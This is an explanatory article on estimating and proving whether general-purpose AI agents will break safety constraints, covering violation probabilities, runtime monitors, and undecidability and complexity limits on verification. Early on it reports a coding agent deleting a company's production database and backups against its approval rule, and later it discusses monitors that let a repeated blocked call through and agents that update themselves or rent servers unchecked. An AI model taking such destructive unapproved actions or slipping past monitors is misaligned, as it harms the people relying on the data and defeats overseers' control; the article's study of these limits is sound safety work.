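# Estimating whether a general-purpose AI agent will violate its safety constraints in deployment

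## What does it mean to estimate the risk that an agent breaks a constraint?

An AI agent is an AI system that repeatedly chooses an action and observes the result until its task ends. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions, which are tool calls, or requests to other software to run a command, send a message or change a file. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and driving among the areas where companies already use such agents. Some of their actions are irreversible, so operators set constraints, which are rules about what must not happen while the agent carries out its task. Estimating the risk of a violation means putting a number, or at least an upper limit, on the chance that the agent will break a constraint in deployment. This is hard for a general-purpose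 agent because people will give it tasks and tools that its testers did not anticipate.

### A coding agent with access to production data

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to its systems but forbids it from deleting production data (the live records that customers depend on) without a person's approval.

A very similar failure happened on April 24, 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the entire production database of a small company called PocketOS. A single call to the company's cloud provider removed the database and the backups. According to the founder, whose account appears in Farrant (2026), *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, the agent had run into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the data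 to get past the problem, although its rules forbade destructive commands without explicit approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

Nobody had asked for a deletion, and neither account mentions an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 596 agent runs built around failures of this kind, which arise with harmless instructions, valid tools and no tampering. Of these runs, 536 are synthetic and 60 are reconstructed from patterns in audits of office agents. The paper distinguishes actions the user never authorized from authorized actions for which the agent skipped a required confirmation. The coding agent's rule covers both, since approval is missing in each.

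The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its next action from what it has seen so far. This rule is usually random because the language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software draws from them, so the same request can end differently each time. The *environment* is everything that responds to the agent, here the databases, the cloud provider and the people who answer its questions. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of actions and observations in one run. For example, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as the name of the tool, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence.

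A *constraint* classifies trajectories as compliant or violating, because a single action rarely determines whether the agent complied. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) illustrates this with pairs of simulated worlds that share the request, the available actions and their effects, but differ in one fact, such as whether an approval exists. The same deletion can comply with the rule in one world and break it in the other. Actions that are each permitted can also combine into a violation. For example, an agent might have permission to move data to a temporary volume and to clear temporary volumes, but if it moves the production database to one and then clears it, the database is lost.

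Finally, a *judge* is the program, model or person that labels a trajectory as compliant or violating. A program may be enough for the deletion rule if it can match each deletion to an approval record and knows which databases are in production. Vaguer rules need a model or a person, and neither is fully reliable. Three annotators who checked 1,147 candidate trajectories for *HINTBench* reached the same accept-or-reject verdict on 71% of them. Several strong models scored above 80 out of 100 at telling risky trajectories from safe ones, but no model reached 37 when it also had to find the risky step and name the specific type of failure.

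Judge errors matter most when violations are rare. If an agent breaks its rule once in 10,000 runs, and a judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 1% of compliant runs, the judge will flag about 101 runs, of which only one is a real violation. An evaluator who trusts these labels will report a violation rate about 100 times too high. A judge that misses violations makes the reported rate too low, which is harder to notice.

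### The violation probability

The *violation probability* is the chance that a run, drawn from a stated distribution of situations, breaks the constraint. A situation $x$ covers whatever is fixed when the run begins: the request, the state of the company's systems, the agent's permissions. Write $D(x)$ for the share of runs that start in situation $x$, and let $V(\tau)$ equal 1 if trajectory $\tau$ breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. Then

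$$p = \mathbb{E}[V(\tau)] = \sum_x D(x) \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid x)\, V(\tau).$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps. At step $t$, with $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen so far, the policy $\pi$ supplies the chance of action $a_t$, and the environment $E$ supplies the chance of the observation $o_t$ that follows:

$$\Pr(\tau \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_t \mid x, h_t, a_t).$$

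So $p$ averages over the randomness in the situations, the agent's own choices and the environment's responses. This construction is standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) also attaches a violation indicator to a random history that an agent and an environment generate together.

Suppose 1% of the coding agent's tasks run into a credential failure like the one at PocketOS, and the agent deletes production data without asking in 1% of those tasks and never in any others. Then $p = 0.01 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000. If the same agent is used at a company with messier systems, where credentials fail in 10% of tasks, the violation probability rises to 1 in 1,000, though the agent hasn't changed. A violation probability depends on both the agent and the distribution, so a figure given without its distribution means very little.

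Many evaluations hold most of these sources of chance fixed. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators commonly run each task once with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word, although deployed agents almost never run that way. They took 72 prompts from a safety benchmark and searched through other trajectories that four models could have produced. On the prompts where all four had behaved safely under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1 (70B) received a mean safety score of 0.88, where the score is the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. The search deliberately favours dangerous branches, so the remaining 0.12 is not the rate of violations in ordinary use, but it does show that an agent that passes a greedy test can also produce unsafe trajectories. Their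 method treats one prompt at a time and takes the environment's responses as given, which corresponds to the inner sum of the formula, so the weights $D(x)$ must be obtained separately.

The formula leaves out how bad a violation is. Deleting a forgotten test table that happens to count as production data and deleting every customer record both make $V$ equal to 1. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses the classical definition of risk, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity. The paper excludes the resulting safety score from its overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look respectable on average. If the constraint is narrow enough, such as one that covers only the main customer database, severity varies less, so differences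 in risk come mostly from differences in probability.

### Why small rates matter

One violation in 10,000 runs sounds safe. But a company with many agents may reach 10,000 runs in a short time, and if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 1/10{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the probability of at least one violation is about 63%. It is near 10% after 1,000 runs and about 95% after 30,000. A company that wants no more than a 1% chance of losing production data over 10,000 runs needs a violation probability of about one in a million per run. These figures assume that runs are independent, but real runs share a model, tools and sometimes a faulty configuration. A later section covers runs that are not independent.

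Other industries account for this kind of accumulation when they set their targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Figures for agents also need a unit. A run may last a minute or a month, so "1 in 10,000 runs" is informative only with a *horizon*, the number of steps over which the claim should hold.

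### Rules that a finite record can break

The deletion rule has the form "never do X". Other rules have the form "eventually do Y": tell the owner about the failed backup, close every file. The difference decides what any test or monitor can find out, and computer scientists settled its exact form long before language models. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops simply repeats its last state) and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. $P$ is a *safety property* if every execution $\sigma$ outside it goes wrong at some identifiable point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it:

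$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\beta \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the execution up to point $i$. $P$ is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P.$$

"Safety" in this technical sense doesn't depend on how much harm a violation would cause, so even a rule against using tabs in source code is a safety property.

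Once the coding agent's unapproved deletion goes through, the violation cannot be undone. PocketOS had its data back by the following Monday, but the run still counts as a violation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses the same convention, counting a trajectory as unsafe once the prohibited sequence has occurred, even if someone later repairs the environment. An operator who cares only about permanent loss would need a different constraint, which would have a different probability of being violated.

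Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the rule "delete nothing until approval arrives, and approval does arrive" combines the safety property that no deletion comes before approval with the liveness property that approval eventually comes. The coding agent's constraint is only the safety property, so a useless agent that waits forever still complies with it.

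These definitions determine what an observer can conclude partway through a run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses three verdicts on a finite record: definitely satisfied, definitely violated, and undetermined. An unapproved deletion definitely violates the rule "never delete production data without approval". A record with no such deletion is undetermined, however long it is, as long as one remains possible. The rule "eventually tell the owner" is definitely satisfied once the agent tells the owner, but no finite period of silence definitely violates it. Some rules are undetermined after any finite record. For example, "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" could always still be satisfied or violated, so a monitor for it would never reach a definite verdict.

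Agent runs usually end, which makes this somewhat less of a problem. Elkoussy and Perez check "never" rules before each tool call executes and leave "eventually" rules until the run is over, when any required step that hasn't happened can be counted as missing. An agent with no scheduled end never reaches that final check. The usual remedy is to add a deadline to the rule. "Tell the owner within an hour" is a safety property because the rule is broken once an hour passes without the owner being told.

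### What open-ended use adds

In a small enough environment, an evaluator could check every possible outcome. Each task in *SwarmSafe-Delta* comes in two versions and offers the agent three scripts to choose from. The environment has no randomness, so running each script once in each version, six executions in total, shows exactly which choices break the policy. The only remaining unknown is how often the agent makes each choice, which repeated runs can measure.

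No such list exists for a general-purpose coding agent. Its users write requests in ordinary language, its tools accept arbitrary commands, and a run can continue for hundreds of steps. Training doesn't cover every case either. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) models an agent that learns from finitely many examples, on a subset of the tasks it may later face. In the formula, the sums over $x$ and $\tau$ have far too many terms to enumerate, and the evaluator does not know the weights $D(x)$. The company in the example can count how often credentials failed last month, but that count leaves out situations that have not arisen yet.

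The weights also change over time. For example, the company may switch to a cloud provider where one call deletes a database together with its backups, or users may notice that the agent handles small repairs well and start giving it migrations. A rate that an evaluator measured correctly in March may be wrong by June, a problem that needs its own section.

### Three claims that people confuse

A developer who says that an agent "will not delete production data" could mean at least three things: that no violation is possible (an *impossibility claim*), that violations are rarer than a stated rate on a stated distribution (a *rate claim*), or that a monitor will catch violations as they happen (a *detection claim*). Each claim needs different evidence, and open-ended use weakens each in a different way. PocketOS had a written rule in the agent's instructions, which doesn't establish any of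 these claims.

A rate claim has the form $p \le \varepsilon$ for a given distribution $D$, and can be supported by test runs or by calculation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation when a policy relies on fallible parts, such as a detector of personal information that errs with some probability each time it runs. The limit holds however the errors correlate with one another, but it can be too low if the failure probabilities used to compute it are too low. For example, a detector may err more often on a new customer's documents. Rate claims are more vulnerable than other claims to an unknown or shifting distribution.

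A detection claim gives the probability that the monitor notices in time when the agent is about to break the rule, but does not measure how often the agent tries. An agent that attempts an unapproved deletion in 1 of 100 runs, behind a monitor that stops 99% of attempts, loses data as often as an unmonitored agent that attempts it once in 10,000 runs, though the two need quite different remedies. A monitor can also notice a violation without preventing it. In one setting that Elkoussy and Perez tested, the software blocks a violating call and issues a warning, then lets the identical call through if the agent repeats it. A monitor can operate without $D$ because it sees the actual situation, but estimating how often it will fail requires $D$. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing constraints on agents, but that its guarantees cover only single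 steps or short horizons.

An impossibility claim states that $V(\tau) = 0$ for every trajectory the system can produce. It is by far the strongest of these claims, because it gives $p = 0$ on every distribution. An agent with a violation probability of zero on one company's tasks might still violate the constraint on other tasks. Only a proof can support an impossibility claim, and such proofs exist for restricted systems. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that, in its formal model, every execution that reaches the designated safe ending complies with the specification. The guarantee applies only to the model and specification as written, so it does not cover a cloud service that deletes backups the specification assumes it keeps. No procedure can decide every impossibility claim when the agent's program and environment are unrestricted.

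## Can anyone prove that an agent will never violate a constraint?

It is possible to prove this for some agents, but the *halting problem*, the question of whether a program will eventually stop or run forever, is an obstacle to a procedure that works for every agent. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure answers this question correctly for every program, assuming unlimited time and memory. Suppose some procedure $H$ did. A programmer could then write a program $G$ that takes the text of a program and uses $H$ to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. $G$ then runs forever if $H$ answers "stops", and stops if $H$ answers "runs forever". When $G$ receives its own text, $H$ is wrong about $G$ either way, so $H$ cannot exist.

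### From halting to deletion

The same impossibility applies to the coding agent that must not delete production data without approval:

1. Take any program $M$.
2. Build an agent $A_M$ that runs $M$ in isolation, with no access to the company's systems. If $M$ stops, the agent deletes the production database without asking. As long as $M$ keeps running, the agent does nothing else.
3. $A_M$ breaks the rule exactly if $M$ stops. The isolation matters here, because otherwise $M$ might delete the data itself.
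4. A checker that was right about every agent would be right about every $A_M$, and so would solve the halting problem.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016 preprint; article published in 2021) reduces the halting problem to predicting harm. It describes a program that runs $M$ and then, if $M$ halts, runs a routine that harms people. Anyone who could always predict whether this program causes harm could therefore also predict whether $M$ halts.

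Coding agents do run programs that nobody has analysed, so this example is less contrived than it looks. An agent might start a build script, wait for it to finish, and then clear what it takes to be a temporary volume. If the volume holds the production database, the agent violates its constraint only if the script finishes. Real systems usually put a time limit on such scripts, which changes the problem considerably.

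*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the impossibility to nearly every rule about behaviour. It concerns *semantic* properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The company would therefore face the same problem if it replaced the deletion rule with "never email a customer". *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent ever acts outside a set of allowed actions. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Anyone can check whether a program contains a deletion command, and a program with no such command and no way to obtain one complies with the deletion rule. But this test also rejects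 programs that contain the command and never run it.

An agent's behaviour also depends on chance and on its environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) accounts for both. The paper is about agents that remain open to correction and shutdown, and it examines what anyone can verify about an agent after an attacker has altered it in an unknown way. Nayebi proves that no procedure can always finish and correctly decide whether a given agent in a given environment has a probability above zero of ever misbehaving. The proof uses an agent like $A_M$ in an environment that does nothing.

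No procedure can estimate the violation probability to within 0.4 for every agent. That probability is 1 for $A_M$ if $M$ stops and 0 if it doesn't, so such a procedure would also solve the halting problem. Randomizing the checker doesn't help either, because *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows how to turn a randomized checker that is right at least two-thirds of the time on each program into a deterministic one that is always right. A method for estimating the violation rates of arbitrary agents therefore needs a finite horizon.

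### Why violations are easier to prove than compliance

The halting argument rules out a perfect checker, but a checker might still be able to prove one of the two answers whenever it is true. Pérez-Acle works out when this is possible. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. Every verdict needs a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time.

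For a violation of the deletion rule, the certificate can be a number of steps within which the deletion occurs. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps in a sandbox. By trying larger and larger numbers, it will eventually catch every violating program. But no system of certificates can cover every compliant program and no violating ones. If one did, the gatekeeper could search for both kinds of certificate at once and would always find one, which would solve the halting problem. A record with no deletion in it leaves the rule undetermined, as discussed in the previous section. Pérez-Acle's theorem is stronger because it holds even when the gatekeeper can read the code as well as watch the program run.

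Confidentiality and responsiveness are worse, because neither compliance nor violation has a complete system of certificates. Here, a program is confidential if it publishes the same sequence of values whether a secret bit is 0 or 1, and responsive if it eventually answers every request. The table gives the programs that the proof uses.

| Rule | A program that complies exactly if $M$ never stops | A program that violates exactly if $M$ never stops |
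|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | Run $M$, then perform the action | None exists, since every violation has a certificate |
| Confidentiality | Run $M$, then publish the secret | If the secret is 0, publish 0 at once. If it is 1, run $M$, then publish 0 |
| Responsiveness | On request number $n$, run $M$ for $n$ steps. Loop forever if it has stopped by then, and answer otherwise | Run $M$, then answer |

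No system of certificates covers every program that never stops, so each program in the table rules out a complete system of certificates for its column. The confidentiality program in the last column shows why even a leak can be impossible to confirm. It publishes a value immediately when the secret is 0, but has published nothing so far when the secret is 1. An observer cannot tell whether the second run is just slow or will never publish anything, which would reveal the secret.

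If a gatekeeper's rules never certify a violating program, some compliant programs will remain uncertified, however many certificates are added. One example is a program that searches for a certificate of its own compliance and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. No such certificate can exist, because finding it would make the program violate the constraint. The program therefore searches forever and complies without ever being certified. Pérez-Acle built this program for four simple certifiers, each time adding fewer than 950 characters to the certifier's own code.

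A compliant program can also be hard to certify even if it never refers to the gatekeeper. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle's example program checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action at the first even number that is not such a sum, so it is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, and the program passed every test of up to a million steps. The tests could catch such a program if its conjecture failed early enough. A comparison program that looked for a square of at least a million violated its rule at step 1,001.

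To see how often ordinary programs cause such trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and watched each one run for a fixed number of steps. About 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The difficulty therefore comes from programs that somebody designs to defeat a checker rather than from typical programs.

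Longer tests did not fix confidentiality in the same way. From 64 steps on, the test wrongly rejected 0.03% to 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and the share did not fall even at 4,096 steps. At the two longest test lengths that Pérez-Acle examined in detail, every wrongly rejected program published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so the two records differed when the test ended.

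Results from random programs are weak evidence of how often deployed agents would be hard to check. The error rates exclude programs whose true status the analysis could not settle, and those may well be the hardest ones. Real agents also aren't random sequences of instructions. A developer who discards every agent that misbehaves during a test keeps the compliant agents and any that misbehave only later, so this selection can make late violations more common among the agents that reach customers.

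### What a perfect checker would need

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) combines limits on computation with limits on testing. Its May 2026 revision states a trilemma in which no verification procedure can have all of the following properties.

- *Soundness*: it certifies no misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it rejects no aligned system.
- *Tractability*: its running time is at most polynomial in the size of the system.

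"Aligned" here means scoring above a set threshold on a formally specified objective, such as compliance with the deletion rule. A procedure can have any two of the properties at once. Exhaustive solvers can be sound and complete for small networks, but they may take exponential time. Methods that check a limited region of inputs can be sound and fast, but they guarantee nothing outside that region. A procedure that approves everything is fast and never rejects an aligned system, but it also approves misaligned ones.

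Deciding whether a standard feedforward network satisfies even a simple property is NP-hard, so no fast procedure is always right unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem rules out even a slow procedure that is always right. Agarwal notes that deployed language models are not in this class because they have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the relevant limit for them is NP-hardness.

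The rest of the proof concerns testing. A fast procedure can try only a limited number of inputs, and two systems may agree on all of them but differ on others. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. A system with $\theta = 0.04$ and one with $\theta = 0.06$ differ only on inputs between those values. A checker that tries no input in that range must give both systems the same verdict, so it either certifies the misaligned one or rejects the aligned one.

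However, the argument covers only what a checker can learn by trying inputs. The paper's definition gives the checker the whole system, and a checker that could read $\theta$ would only need to compare it with 0.05. The testing limit therefore applies to a customer who can only send requests to a vendor's model. A developer who can inspect the weights faces the computational limit instead, but that is a worst-case result, so many individual networks may still be easy to check.

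Agarwal also tried a sound and fast method on a small trained network with 32 hidden units, checking whether its output stayed at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified up to 49% of the region but could not certify all of it. This supports the trilemma less than Agarwal suggests, because the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of points. The property may have been false somewhere in the region, in which case a sound method should not have certified the whole region.

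### One agent instead of all agents

All of these theorems concern a checker that must work for every agent in a large class. They show that every checker fails on some agent, but not that all checkers fail on the same agent. A company that wants to deploy one agent needs a proof about that agent only.

A variant of the Goldbach program shows how such a proof can become available. In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker form of the conjecture, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026). In this form, every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The original conjecture is still open, so nobody can yet prove that Pérez-Acle's program is safe. But a program that performs the forbidden action only if it finds a counterexample to the weaker statement is now provably safe.

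The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how primes are distributed, has an equivalent form that a computer can check one whole number at a time, so a program could search for a counterexample in the same way. That program also became provably safe in November 2026, when the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the hypothesis. The proof runs to roughly 17 million lines of code, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Neither advance changed the fact that the halting problem has no general solution.

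It may also be impossible to prove that a particular agent will comply. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If an agent searches for a contradiction in such a set of axioms and deletes the database only if it finds one, it will never violate a constraint against deleting the database as long as the axioms are consistent. This can't be proved from those axioms, though it might be provable from stronger ones. The undecidability theorems therefore don't rule out a proof for any particular agent, but a chosen set of axioms may not be sufficient to prove that the agent will comply.

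*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's results that sufficiently powerful AI models will be unpredictable. This is partly right even for a single agent. If an agent runs whatever program a user supplies, no procedure can predict for every such program whether the run will end. But an agent can be unpredictable in general and still obey a particular rule. For example, an agent with no route to the production database cannot delete the data, whatever it computes.

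Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss proofs for a related reason. They argue that verification methods work only for highly restricted programs, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as input and need a programming language that can express any computation. But such a language can also express many simple programs. Pérez-Acle's examples include two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which a gatekeeper can recognize from their text and safely approve. The objection is more convincing if the tasks people want done require programs too complicated to verify, but the halting problem does not show that they do.

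Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, is sceptical of general alignment guarantees but likewise reads the theorems as worst-case results. A restricted system or a narrow property may still be easy to verify. Melo and colleagues argue that developers can start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties, so they never have to judge an arbitrary finished system.

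### Do agents that always stop escape the problem?

In the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues propose that developers build only agents that are guaranteed to stop. A standard neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always finishes. If its input has $L$ bits, a checker can in principle try all $2^L$ inputs and judge every output. An agent is harder to check because it runs the network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a step counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They claim that a computer could then check whether the agent is safe, but not that stopping makes it safe.

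Requiring an agent to stop is not enough to make its safety decidable. Suppose an agent receives a file with $n$ lines, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and deletes the production database if $M$ has stopped by then. Every run of this agent ends, but some file causes a deletion if and only if $M$ eventually stops. No procedure can therefore decide for all such agents whether they are safe on every file. The proposal works because Melo and colleagues also fix the size of the input. With limits on the number of steps and on the length of the input, including whatever the agent's tools return, only finitely many cases remain.

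Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal on other grounds, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The theorem concerns statements about finite structures, such as a table recording a computer's memory at each moment of a run. Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. In the proof, he takes an arbitrary program $M$ and writes a statement describing a complete run that ends with $M$ stopping. Some finite table fits that description if and only if $M$ stops, so we could also use a list of everything true in all finite structures to identify the programs that never stop.

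This means that exhaustive search can in principle determine whether an agent is safe on a given finite machine, but no procedure can determine for every agent whether it is safe on all finite machines. Likewise, a checker can determine whether the agent that reads files is safe for any one file length, but not for all lengths together.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed machine, so the dispute is over which guarantee an evaluator needs. A company runs its agent on particular servers with particular limits, and a proof for those servers is enough. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a truly general AI needs a guarantee for all machines, because it can modify itself and nobody knows which configuration it will produce next.

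This reply is only partly convincing. An agent that rewrites its own program within a fixed amount of memory is still the same finite machine, because the program is stored in that memory. An exhaustive search over the memory's possible states would cover every version the agent could turn itself into. The proof stops applying if the vendor replaces the underlying model or if the agent gets more hardware, as a coding agent with access to a cloud account could do by renting another server.

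For changes like these, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine for every program whether a modification preserves its safety. For example, suppose the current version of an agent runs a program $M$ in isolation and prints "done" if $M$ stops, and an update replaces the printing with a deletion. The current version is safe, but the updated one is safe only if $M$ never stops. A safety certificate for the current version can therefore leave open whether the updated one is safe.

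An operator who controls updates can keep the old version running until someone has checked the new one. The operator can also refuse any update that comes without a proof, though this means refusing some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita warns that a changed system may act before anyone has recertified it, and this applies to an agent that can update itself or rent servers without waiting for permission. If the agent has fixed hardware, limited inputs and no way to change either, its evaluator does not need the universal guarantee. An exhaustive search of the agent's states would settle whether it can violate its constraint, but a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ possible states.

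## Does restricting the agent or the horizon make proof feasible?

Limiting an agent's time and memory makes an exhaustive search possible in principle, but the search may take far longer than anyone can wait, even when each run is short. Proof is practical only for agents with few states and few actions.

### The price of a time limit

Suppose an operator stops every program after $T$ steps. If a program makes no random choices, a checker can find out whether it performs a forbidden action by running it in a sandbox for $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can get the answer sooner for every program by reading the code. His proof resembles Turing's and uses a program $d_T$ that runs the checker on $d_T$'s own code, performs the forbidden action if the checker approves it, and otherwise does nothing. If the checker answers early enough for $d_T$ to react, its answer is wrong. A checker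 that is always right must therefore run for at least a constant fraction of $T$ steps on $d_T$.

The program $d_T$ is also short. It consists of a fixed part, which contains the checker, and the number $T$, which takes only 30 bits to write down for a limit of a billion steps. When Pérez-Acle ran several checkers, each against its own version of $d_T$, only the checker that used the entire budget was right at every $T$.

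A program with $m$ bits of memory needs to be run for at most $2^m$ steps, because by then it has either acted or begun to repeat itself. Exhaustive search is therefore close to the best method in the worst case. A check that is always faster than a sandbox run must sometimes be wrong or return no answer. Returning no answer is often acceptable, because a system that rejects every program it cannot quickly approve still never admits a violating one.

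### An agent that violates only if a formula has a solution

Random choices add another cost, because a sandbox run then shows only one of many possible trajectories. Consider a coding agent that draws $n$ random bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and deletes the production database only if the bits satisfy a fixed logical formula $\varphi$. All $2^n$ strings of bits are equally likely, so its violation probability is

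$$p = \frac{\text{number of strings that satisfy } \varphi}{2^n}.$$

For example, three of the eight possible strings of three bits satisfy "($x_1$ or $x_2$) and not $x_3$", so $p = 3/8$. If we add "and not $x_1$ and not $x_2$", no string satisfies the formula and $p = 0$. If exactly one string of 40 bits satisfies a formula, $p = 2^{-40}$, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

The violation probability $p$ is zero exactly when the formula $\varphi$ has no solution, and deciding whether it is zero is coNP-hard. A question is *coNP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every yes-or-no question whose "no" answers have short, easily checked proofs. Here, a string that satisfies $\varphi$ is a short proof that the answer is "no". Unless P = NP, no fast method works for every formula. A short horizon doesn't help, because the agent evaluates the formula only once. Computing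 $p$ exactly is harder, because it requires counting the solutions.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, uses nearly the same construction. His policy receives $m$ bits as input and acts safely exactly when they make a formula true, so it is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Yao concludes that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, meaning it is coNP-hard and also in coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. He extends the result to error tolerances below $2^{-m}$.

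Yao's proof does not support his further claim that the tolerances society will demand, such as one error in a billion, are too small to verify for any sufficiently complex system. With $m = 40$, the proof covers only tolerances below about one in a trillion, and the range shrinks as $m$ grows. It covers one in a billion only if $m$ is at most 29, and then a computer can try all of the inputs, since there are at most 537 million. For larger $m$, it may still be hard to decide exactly which side of one in a billion an error rate falls on. But an evaluator who accepts some margin can estimate the rate by sampling, which takes billions of runs however large $m$ is.

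### Nayebi's "decidable island"

Nayebi argues that a finite horizon $H$ creates a "decidable island" on which an auditor can verify safety quickly, while learning almost nothing else about the agent. His Proposition 5 defines an agent in a given environment as safe if its probability of misbehaving within $H$ steps is exactly zero. It states that a randomized algorithm can recognize the safe cases in polynomial time. The algorithm in the proof works as follows:

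1. Run the agent for $H$ steps, and record 1 if it misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Add random noise to the record to protect privacy.
3. Repeat this many times and average the results.
4. Declare the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

This procedure cannot distinguish zero from a small positive probability. If the formula agent has a violation probability of $2^{-40}$, it will almost certainly behave well in every run anyone has time for, so the algorithm will classify it as safe even though it is unsafe under the definition. An agent that deletes the database in 10% of its runs would also pass, because its average would be close to 0.1, and more runs would only make this wrong verdict more certain.

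A better test could not make the proposition true as stated. Any algorithm that met the definition would decide whether any given formula has no solution, a coNP-complete problem, in randomized polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

The proof also has a smaller gap. It limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than 1/2, which is too loose for a cutoff of 1/4. With an error of up to 1/2, an agent that never misbehaves could get an estimate of 0.4 and fail, while one that misbehaves in 70% of runs could get 0.2 and pass. Increasing the number of runs by a constant factor fixes this, because an estimate accurate to within 1/4 is enough to separate agents that never misbehave from agents that misbehave in more than half of their runs.

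The repaired result is still useful because it shows that, with a finite horizon, coarse claims about the violation rate can be checked with few runs, though claims that a violation is impossible cannot. Without a horizon, no procedure can estimate the violation probability of every agent even to within 0.4. With a horizon and no privacy noise, 43 independent runs are enough to estimate it to within 0.25 with 99% confidence, however complicated the agent is. But distinguishing a rate of zero from a rate of at least $\gamma$ takes a number of runs that grows at least in proportion to $1/\gamma$, which for the formula agent means on the order of $2^n$ runs.

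### Narrow networks and transformers

Neural networks have a more regular structure than arbitrary programs, but checking them is still NP-hard in general. Katz and colleagues proved this in 2017 for *ReLU networks*, in which each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. For such a network, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given region produces a forbidden output. Deciding whether the region contains no such input is the complementary problem, so it is coNP-complete.

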